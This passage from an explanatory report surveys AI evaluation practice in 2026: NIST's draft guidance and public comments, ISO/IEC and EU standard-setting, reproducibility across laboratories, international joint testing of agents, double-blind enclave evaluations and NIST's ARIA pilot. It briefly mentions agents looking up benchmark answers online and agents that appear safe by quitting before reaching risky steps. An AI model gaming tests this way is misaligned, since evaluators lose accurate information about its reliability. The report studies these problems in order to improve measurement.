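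The draft also covers agents. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), the Box Commons, a small group that works on standards for AI behaviour, praises the draft's guidance on scaffolds, limits on an agent's tokens, time and cost, and when to stop an agent on an open-ended task. All of these can change a score, so readers need to know them to compare two results. Smith adds that CAISI treats internet access as a particularly important choice because an agent with access may look up the answers, as Princeton's agents did on GAIA.

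CAISI describes two other emerging practices: measuring worst-case behaviour when the stakes are high, and releasing transcripts of what the system did. Both would help people study reliability, although CAISI wrote the draft mainly for measuring capability.

### What the Princeton researchers asked for

Princeton researchers who studied reliability wanted NIST to make it a separate objective in its draft guidance, and pointed out that NIST had already committed itself to this. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, makes "valid and reliable" the basis of trustworthy AI. It takes its definition of reliability from an ISO/IEC vocabulary: performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. That is close to the classical engineering definition. An evaluator could still follow the draft guidance and measure only an average success rate.

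Their requests cover most of the nine practices:

| Practice | Requested change |
| --- | --- |
| Define the objective | List consistency, robustness, predictability and safety alongside capability |
| Select benchmarks | Check that they allow repeated runs, changed conditions, confidence ratings and explicit rules |
| Design the protocol | Make repeated runs a basic requirement, and add tests with reworded tasks and failing tools |
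| Debug | Warn that faulty tasks can distort reliability scores |
| Analyse the results | Report how results vary on each task, the worst outcomes and the range of severity |
| Share data | Treat transcripts as necessary for evaluating safety |
| Make qualified claims | Don't infer reliability from a single run or from higher accuracy, and state whether a person will supervise the agent |

The request to make repeated runs mandatory is the most debatable. An evaluator who only wants an average success rate usually learns more from new questions than from repeats, so CAISI is right to leave the number of runs open in that case. But measuring consistency requires more than one run of each task, so an evaluator who claims an agent is ready to work alone should have to repeat the tasks. NIST could meet both needs by tying the number of runs to the claim the evaluator wants to make.

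The researchers also wrote that faulty tasks can distort reliability scores more than accuracy scores. Their results on τ-bench's airline tasks support this for calibration at most.

The comment used results for 14 models from the study's preprint, which still had the faulty consistency formula. This weakens one piece of its evidence, the finding that overall reliability had improved only marginally while accuracy rose, but the comment's requests don't depend on the size of that improvement.

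Princeton University researchers also suggested that NIST learn from aviation, where staff can report incidents anonymously. They proposed sorting reports of AI failures by the kinds of reliability involved. If many incidents began with a reworded request, for instance, testers would know to focus more on paraphrases.

### What civil rights groups asked for

Eighteen civil rights and civil society organisations, including the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), sent a joint response. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes how the alliance tried out the draft by testing whether language models that recommend houses would steer buyers of different races towards different areas. NFHA concluded that the most important decisions came at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure, and that a well-run test could still miss discrimination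 if nobody had set out to look for it.

The groups therefore asked NIST to add two kinds of discrimination to the first practice, for systems used in areas such as housing, lending and employment. Disparate treatment means a system responds differently to identical requests from people in different protected groups, such as races or religions. Disparate impact means its results are worse for one group, even if it applies the same rule to everyone. The groups also wanted evaluators to record whether a benchmark can detect such differences, and to report results separately for each group.

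Reporting results for each group separately matters because an average can hide a group that gets much worse service. If one group makes up four fifths of customers, an agent that succeeds for 95% of that group and 70% of the rest has an average of 90%, the same as an agent that succeeds for 90% of each group.

A test for disparate treatment works much like a robustness test, since the tester keeps the request the same and changes a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the buyer's name. But Princeton's robustness score could miss disparate treatment. If a model recommends suitable houses to two buyers with the same budget but sends them to different neighbourhoods, a benchmark might count both answers as successes, leaving the success rate unchanged.

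Some of NFHA's other requests came from problems in its housing test. Staff who checked the raw data by hand found invented content and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed, so the groups wanted NIST to recommend human review and field tests alongside automated scoring. The alliance also realised that the company behind its LLM judge might withdraw that model, which would break the test. The groups wanted evaluators to monitor systems after release and to plan for replacing the judge. Planning for a replacement is sensible in any long-running evaluation, because a new judge may grade the same answers differently and make a system seem to have changed.

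In several places the letter asks NIST to "require" something, which NIST can't do in voluntary guidance. NIST could adopt most of these requests as recommendations, but companies would be free to ignore them.

The Box Commons wrote that insurers already use evaluation results to price AI liability cover, and asked NIST to explain how the practices apply when a system's certification depends on the result. It also asked for guidance on how often to repeat an evaluation, since companies keep updating their models.

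### No final version yet

NIST appears not to have published a final version or replied publicly to the commenters by early December 2026, so it isn't possible to tell which requests it accepted. CAISI said at the outset that it did not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders will find it harder to learn why the final text differs from the draft.

According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November, the centre's new director lasted only days in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. The centre's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

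Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Some critics fear that officials could tone down findings to suit the technology industry, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. None of these reports mentions AI 800-2, though any of the events they describe may have delayed it.

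*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", or SI. The centre's name then changed from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that exceeds human abilities, but the centre uses SI in its documents for the same systems it used to call AI.

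### The international network's guide

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, published *Best Practice*, a guide to automated testing. The guide is for outside evaluators, who may have little money and usually rely on benchmarks that other people have built. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

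The guide builds on NIST's draft and follows the same order but stops before the analysis and reporting of results. It recommends that evaluators define precisely what they want to measure, survey existing benchmarks and read some of the questions themselves. They should check that a benchmark is neither too easy nor too hard, that it has enough varied questions, and that models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. If software grades the answers, evaluators should compare a representative sample of its grades with human judgments. The members also warn that evaluators who rely on automation may end up measuring whatever is easiest to score.

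The members advise evaluators who compare models to always grade every model in the same way, but allow them to vary the prompt. If the aim is to learn the most a model can do, a prompt that works well for one model but badly for another is a poor test of the second. The members call the search for better prompts and settings capability elicitation, and they want evaluators to record each change.

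Elicitation can make a system look more reliable than it will be in use. Suppose a model succeeds on 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% or 40% of tasks, depending on which of five wordings is used for the instructions. An evaluator who looks for the best wording will report 80%, while users who choose among the five at random will get 60% on average. The members partly address this by telling evaluators who want to measure reliability or typical performance to make sure their results reflect how the model would actually perform.

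The guide does not cover evaluations of agents, although many of its practices apply to them too. For questions such as agent reliability and scaffold design, the network directs readers to NIST AI 800-2, an example protocol from METR, the Princeton study and the checklist by Zhu and colleagues for building agent benchmarks. NIST's draft will help those readers with scaffolds and budgets but much less with reliability, which is why the Princeton researchers had asked NIST to add it. Of these four sources, only the Princeton study sets out a full method for measuring agent reliability, and no standards body has adopted that method.

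### Measuring how much AI helps people

In its January announcement, CAISI also promised guidance on other kinds of evaluation. On 24 November 2026 the renamed centre released another draft, NIST SP 2400-801, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is how much better people can do a task with AI than they could without it, for example by using an internet search.

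Researchers usually measure uplift by randomly dividing people into two groups, letting only one group use the AI system, and comparing the results. If 65 out of 100 people succeed with the system and 50 out of 100 without it, the uplift is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 29 points. Narrowing that interval takes many more participants, whereas researchers can run a model on a benchmark thousands of times at much lower cost.

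An uplift experiment also differs from an agent benchmark because it measures people working with the system, so its result can't show how reliable the system would be by itself. An erratic system could still be very helpful if people noticed and corrected its mistakes, but it could do harm if they trusted its wrong answers.

In August 2026, NIST also introduced TEVV-Athlon, a broader framework for assessing the effects of AI systems in actual use (NIST, 2026). Organisations can adapt it to their own applications.

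### How ISO and IEC agree on a standard

NIST can publish guidance on its own authority, but an international standard requires the agreement of many countries. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop AI standards together, mainly through a subcommittee called SC 42. National standards bodies, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), send experts and vote on the standards.

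A project starts with a proposal, which the subcommittee's members must approve. Experts write a working draft, and the members comment on it until they reach consensus. ISO defines consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, in which no important group still firmly opposes a substantial part of the text. All the national bodies then vote on the draft. If they ask for technical changes, they vote again on the revised text before publication.

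A draft passes if at least two thirds of the votes from the subcommittee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count. If 40 participating members vote and nobody else does, 27 votes in favour meet the two-thirds requirement, but the 13 votes against are more than a quarter. The draft needs at least 30 votes in favour, so a minority of 11 can stop it.

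The whole process takes about three years on average. If the length of the tasks that leading models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double ten times in three years, a thousandfold increase. A standard that names particular benchmarks would probably be out of date by the time it appeared. General methods, such as how to calculate a confidence interval, would last much longer.

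ISO and IEC also publish documents with less authority than a full standard. A technical specification covers work that is still developing, and a technical report provides information without setting requirements. These are some of their published documents that bear on reliability and testing:

| Document | Type | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) | Technical report | Ways to assess the robustness of neural networks |
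| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) | Full standard | Mathematical proofs of robustness |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) | Technical specification | How well machine-learning systems classify things |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022) | Technical specification | Vocabulary, including the definition of reliability that NIST uses |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025) | Technical specification | Overview of testing AI systems |

The full standard on robustness shows how hard it is to apply earlier work to agents. Its methods can prove, for example, that no change to an image's pixels below a set size will alter a classifier's answer. They work because engineers can measure the size of such a change. Nobody has a comparable measure for all the ways a customer might reword a request, and an agent's answer may also depend on web pages that change from day to day.

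NIST's Zero Drafts project is trying to speed up this process by writing a thorough first draft with help from the public, then handing it to a standards organisation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes the first one, which contains guidance and templates for the information developers publish about their AI systems. Supplying the first draft also gives the United States early influence on what other countries discuss. This matches the stated aims of NIST's AI centre, which, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, will work with NIST staff to ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards" and will oppose foreign regulation that it considers burdensome.

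### European standards and the AI Act

In the European Union, a standard can help a company show that it has obeyed the law. The EU's AI Act sets legal duties in general terms, and the European Commission has asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the technical detail. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. National standards bodies collect comments during a public enquiry and normally hold a weighted vote on the final text. If the standard passes, the national bodies must adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

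After a standard passes the vote, it has legal effect under the Act only once the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the duties it covers. A company may use another method, but it must show that the method is good enough.

The committee's work includes standards on risk management, cybersecurity, and accuracy and robustness. The Commission's original deadline for this work was April 2025, but the first draft to reach public enquiry, on quality management, did so only at the end of October that year. CEN and CENELEC then aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. To save time, they allowed some delayed drafts to skip the final vote if the enquiry went well. When a draft skips that vote, national bodies lose one opportunity to object to a standard that is meant to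 carry legal weight.

The standard on accuracy and robustness should supply the details of how to meet Article 15 of the Act. The article requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and their instructions must state their accuracy and how the provider measured it. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, partly because the standards weren't ready.

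The main kinds of document differ in who approves them and in what happens to a company that ignores them:

| Document | Who approves it | If a company ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST AI 800-2 or the network's guide | The institutes that wrote it | No direct penalty |
| ISO/IEC standard | National standards bodies, by vote | No direct penalty |
| Harmonised European standard | National standards bodies, then the European Commission | The company must show in another way that it obeys the law |
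| Article 15 of the AI Act | The European Parliament and the EU's member states | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Voluntary guidance can have legal consequences. A customer can write it into a contract, and a court may consult it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. A company in that position would have a stronger defence if it could show it had followed recognised testing practices.

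Makers of the most advanced general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act, and they can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. The network notes that the code requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, meaning that the test is sound and its results hold outside the test.

Article 15 covers only part of what researchers mean by reliability. It requires high-risk systems to "perform consistently" throughout their lives, but this seems to mean that their accuracy and robustness shouldn't decline over time, not that they must give the same result each time they repeat a task. Providers must state a system's accuracy, but the article doesn't require them to state its calibration or how often it succeeds on every one of several attempts. An ordinary airline chatbot probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so Article 15 wouldn't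 apply to it.

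## How evaluation methods are checked

Simulations like NIST's can check a statistical formula because the researchers choose the true answer beforehand. Nobody knows the true reliability of a real agent, so checking a whole test procedure requires other evidence. The most basic evidence is whether a second laboratory gets the same result.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

In measurement science, repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a measurement with the same set-up. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories make the measurement, each with its own staff and equipment. If s_r is the standard deviation of repeated results within a laboratory, and s_L is the standard deviation between the laboratories' long-run averages, the overall standard deviation is

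s_R = √( s_r² + s_L² )

Suppose an agent's benchmark score has a spread of 2 points within laboratories and 5 points between them. The overall spread is √(4 + 25), or 5.4 points, nearly all of it due to differences between laboratories. A laboratory that repeats the whole benchmark reduces only its own part:

| Design | Standard deviation of the average score |
| --- | --- |
| One laboratory, benchmark run once | 5.4 points |
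| One laboratory, benchmark run ten times | 5.0 points |
| Five laboratories, once each | 2.4 points |
| Five laboratories, ten times each | 2.3 points |

Suppose one laboratory scores an agent at 70% and another scores a competing agent at 76%. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of 7.6 points, so the six-point gap could easily come from differences between the laboratories rather than the agents.

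To separate the variance between laboratories from the variance within them, several laboratories have to test the same system several times each. The variance between laboratories is then the variance of their averages minus s_r²/n, where s_r² is the variance within a laboratory and n is the number of times each laboratory ran the benchmark. Laboratories testing agents can differ in many ways, including the scaffold, the time limit, the judge and the software on the test machine. The developer may also update the model between one laboratory's test and the next.

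Laboratories can agree on a wrong result. For example, every laboratory using τ-bench's original answer keys would have marked some agents wrong for following the airline's policy.

### The joint exercise on agents

Government AI institutes in an international network have tested models together three times. One of the first two exercises covered how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The third covered agents, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports its results. Nine of the network's ten members took part, all except the United States. They did not name the models because they wanted to learn about testing methods, not rank products.

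One half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore ran the main tests, while other institutes translated the 156 tasks from English into eight languages and graded the results, so this half compared graders more than laboratories. One LLM judge disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and a second on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient. In one task, they mistook a request to move money out of stolen accounts for a harmless one. People also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

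In the other half, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on two sets of cybersecurity puzzles: Cybench, with 40 tasks, and InterCode, with 79. All three institutes began with the same settings, including a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each institute then varied different settings:

| Change | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Temperature raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average score on InterCode fell by about 39%; model F was much less sensitive |
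| Token limit doubled to 5 million | Almost no improvement |
| Two other prompts | On InterCode, E fell from 67.5% to 62.0% and 62.8%, and F from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8% |
| Command-line or Python tool removed | Scores fell somewhat; without the Python tool, token use on InterCode rose about 13-fold for E and 120-fold for F |

In a statistical model of all the results, the choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Temperature was the only setting with a statistically significant effect, and only on model E. Model F ran with extra limits on which words it could choose, which may be why temperature affected it less. Two laboratories that report the same temperature may therefore allow very different amounts of randomness. The drops of about five points with new prompts were not statistically significant, but a drop that size would still matter to someone comparing two models' scores.

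The exercise provides evidence about which differences in set-up could make laboratories disagree, but it didn't measure reproducibility in the strict sense, which is how much laboratories disagree when they all follow the same instructions. The statistical model has terms for tokens, tools, prompts and temperature but none for the institute, so it can't estimate s_L.

Reading the logs turned up problems that couldn't be seen in the scores. The instructions for one InterCode task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the test machine couldn't reach a file on the internet, and both models failed all ten times. The wrong file name would have misled agents in every laboratory, but a laboratory with a different network connection might have got a different score on the second task.

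The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes one of these lessons, the need to check automated grades against human judgments. The guide doesn't cover agents, so it leaves out most of the exercise's lessons about tools and token limits. It is hard to tell how much of the guide comes from the exercise. NIST hosted the network's members in December 2025 and says the preliminary consensus there reflected many of the efforts of its own AI centre, including the draft of AI 800-2.

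### Two institutes, two test set-ups

Singapore and South Korea came closer to a reproducibility test. The two institutes agreed on 12 everyday office, customer-service and personal tasks, the main features of the scaffold and the grading criteria, and then each built its own version of the test (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). In Korea's version, for example, the agent has to call a tool to ask the simulated user a question, while in Singapore's the agent and the user take turns.

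The institutes also adopted a recommendation from the joint exercise to write grading instructions for individual tasks. Each task has 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, which name specific facts where possible. For example, a judge has to decide whether an email contained an API key (a password for software), not whether it contained "sensitive information".

None of the three agents the institutes tested was fully correct and fully safe across all the scenarios. That conclusion is more trustworthy because it came from two separately built tests. But the institutes deliberately let many details differ between the tests, so if an agent scored higher in one country than in the other, nobody could tell which detail caused the difference.

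An agent that gives up before it opens a confidential file can't leak the contents, which is a problem for any safety score. Baek and colleagues also address this by leaving out of the score any criterion that the agent never got far enough to break, and they track how often this happens. If a task has ten safety criteria, an agent that reaches two and meets both scores 100%, while an agent that reaches all ten and meets nine scores 90%. The first would look safer to a reader who didn't know how many criteria each agent reached.

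### NIST's tests on hidden data

On 24 July, NIST (2026) published the road map for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tries to prevent contamination by keeping the test data secret. Organisations with unpublished data can submit a dataset and a task, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with their uncertainty.

The first three tests are for vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists them:

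| Field | Task | Trials | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantum science | A basic step in controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Genomics | A basic step in checking differences between a person's DNA and a reference | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety | Recognising emergencies and similar events | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

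A detection cost function normally gives separate weights to missed events and false alarms. A model that misses few emergencies can therefore score better than one that makes fewer mistakes overall, which is sensible if a missed fire does far more harm than a wasted trip.

AITE started with results from a single model, so it is too early to judge how well it works. Developers and data owners have to trust NIST with their material, which it promises to protect as controlled government information. All three measures are averages, and none shows whether a model gives the same answer twice. Keeping the data hidden also doesn't make a test representative. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that results shouldn't be expected to carry over to new data and tasks, though some generalisation may become possible when there are many more tests.

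### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

Evaluators who test a commercial model over the internet normally send their questions to its developer. Few developers will give them a copy of the model instead. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial of a method meant to avoid the risks of both arrangements (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own private prompts.

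The method described in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) depends on a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the company running the machine can't read it. Either the developer or the evaluator rents the enclave, which produces a signed fingerprint of the software running on it. Both sides use the fingerprint to check that this is the software they agreed on. The developer then uploads the model, and the evaluator uploads the prompts. Each side also uploads code and may hide parts of it from the other. An automatic check is meant to confirm that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out. The code runs only after both sides approve it, and the enclave then releases the results to whichever side they have chosen.

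This protects both sides as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together to break it. In the pilot, though, Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and Google's services also signed and verified the enclave's report on its software. Some of the code that runs Gemini was proprietary, and rewriting it would have taken too much work, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it or limit it to approved functions. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but the technical report supports only the weaker claim that seeing them would have been much harder than usual.

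The pilot by Trask and colleagues is evidence that the procedure can be carried out with a commercial model, but it provides no evidence about Gemini because they published no scores. It used a small model on a single graphics chip, but the largest models would need many linked chips. The main obstacle was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

Even perfect secrecy would not solve every problem. The enclave can confirm which software ran inside it, but not that customers get the same model. Secret questions are also harder to correct. Outsiders found the errors in τ-bench's airline tasks because the tasks were public, and the same errors in a hidden test might have lasted for years.

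Developers can also run a test many times and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite an AI company that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and published the top scorer. If 27 equally good versions each had a score with a standard error of one point, the highest score would be about two points too high by luck alone. AITE would partly remedy this, because NIST plans to post the results of every system submitted.

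### People using the system: NIST's ARIA pilot

Even hidden benchmarks use questions written in advance. In NIST's programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), people also talk to the systems. According to NIST, five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot. Each application performed one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without revealing the plot, planning meals around a person's diet, and planning a trip. The tasks stand in for more serious risks, so keeping a plot twist secret, for example, represents protecting private data.

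NIST tested the applications at three levels. Model testing used a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary purpose, such as planning a meal, until they felt they had what they needed. Annotators then labelled 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

The pilot report by NIST (2025) combines these answers into a Contextual Robustness Index, which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores for greater risk. It gives three examples:

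| | Application A, travel | Application B, television | Application C, meals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

In all three examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three levels. This stops a good result at one level from hiding a bad one at another, but it also lets a single unusual level determine the score.

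NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, because each did a different job. Comparing the levels of testing within one application is more informative. Applications A and B looked safer with fixed prompts than in field testing, while C looked much riskier. The lists were short, with eight prompts about meals, five about travel and three about television. Several of the meal prompts were awkward, such as a request for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". People planning their own dinner probably asked for easier things. Three applications are too few to establish a pattern, but these results are a reason to be cautious about predicting ordinary use from a handful of prepared questions.

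Users and annotators also judged the same field tests differently. Users' answers gave a lower risk than annotators' labels for the travel application (1.67 against 3.06) and the meals application (2.03 against 3.56), but a higher risk for the television application (5.00 against 3.58). These gaps are hard to interpret because the two groups answered different questions. One likely reason for the gap in travel is that users can't tell a bus route is invented until they try to take it. Companies that rely on customer ratings to find mistakes would miss errors of this kind.

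When NIST first asked the annotators whether an application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not decide 111 times. Yes made up 29% of the yes-or-no answers at first, and 18% in a smaller, calibrated set. The two sets may not cover the same conversations, so calibration may explain only part of the drop.

Field testing is more realistic than a benchmark but less realistic than deployment. NIST told the testers to imagine planning a trip, so nobody lost money or missed a flight because of a wrong answer. NIST is still working on margins of error, so the example scores don't include them. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations.

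### Do test scores predict failures in use?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have scored a set of agents with a recommended procedure and then checked whether those with better scores failed less often after release. This is the most important missing evidence. Without it, buyers have good reasons to prefer a careful test to a careless one, but they can't convert a test score into an expected number of failures.

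*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that systems with strong benchmark results often fail to be reliably useful in practice. Among the reasons it gives are that testers treat an easily scored measure as if it were the thing they care about, and that they mistake short-term or AI-assisted performance for lasting ability. Both explanations are plausible, but neither provides a failure rate to compare with a benchmark score. *AlphaEval* (2026) takes 94 tasks from the needs of seven companies that use agents in their business, and keeps their vague instructions and long documents. That should make its scores more relevant to work, but they are still test scores. OpenAI's figures for its own research agents come from everyday use and suggest that METR's chart overstates what agents can do at work. But they measure success on different tasks, not how often a tested agent later caused harm.

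One obstacle is that few agents have both benchmark scores and data from real use. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 75% of the teams in its case studies evaluated their agents without a benchmark. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which randomly assign each user one of two versions. These teams may know a lot about how their agents fail, but they have no benchmark score to compare it with.

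Companies also tend to release only the agents that test well, which makes a good test look less useful than it is. Suppose test scores and reliability in use both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.7 across all agents. If companies released only the better-scoring half, a researcher studying those agents would find a correlation of about 0.5. Operators lower the observed correlation further when they send the hardest requests to people or fix a fault as soon as a customer complains.

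A study would also need a fair count of failures, which researchers could get by having people check a random sample of conversations. Counting only complaints would miss the mistakes customers don't notice. Testing for a severe failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would require 3,000 conversations. An airline with 10,000 requests a day could collect that many in less than a day, though checking them would take much longer.

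Companies that run A/B tests could produce some of this evidence cheaply. An airline, for example, could score two versions of its agent with a published procedure and then assign customers to them at random. Both versions would face the same mix of requests, so the airline could see whether the version with the better score made fewer mistakes. One such comparison would prove little, but fifty from different companies would be enough to tell whether the procedure usually picks the more reliable agent.
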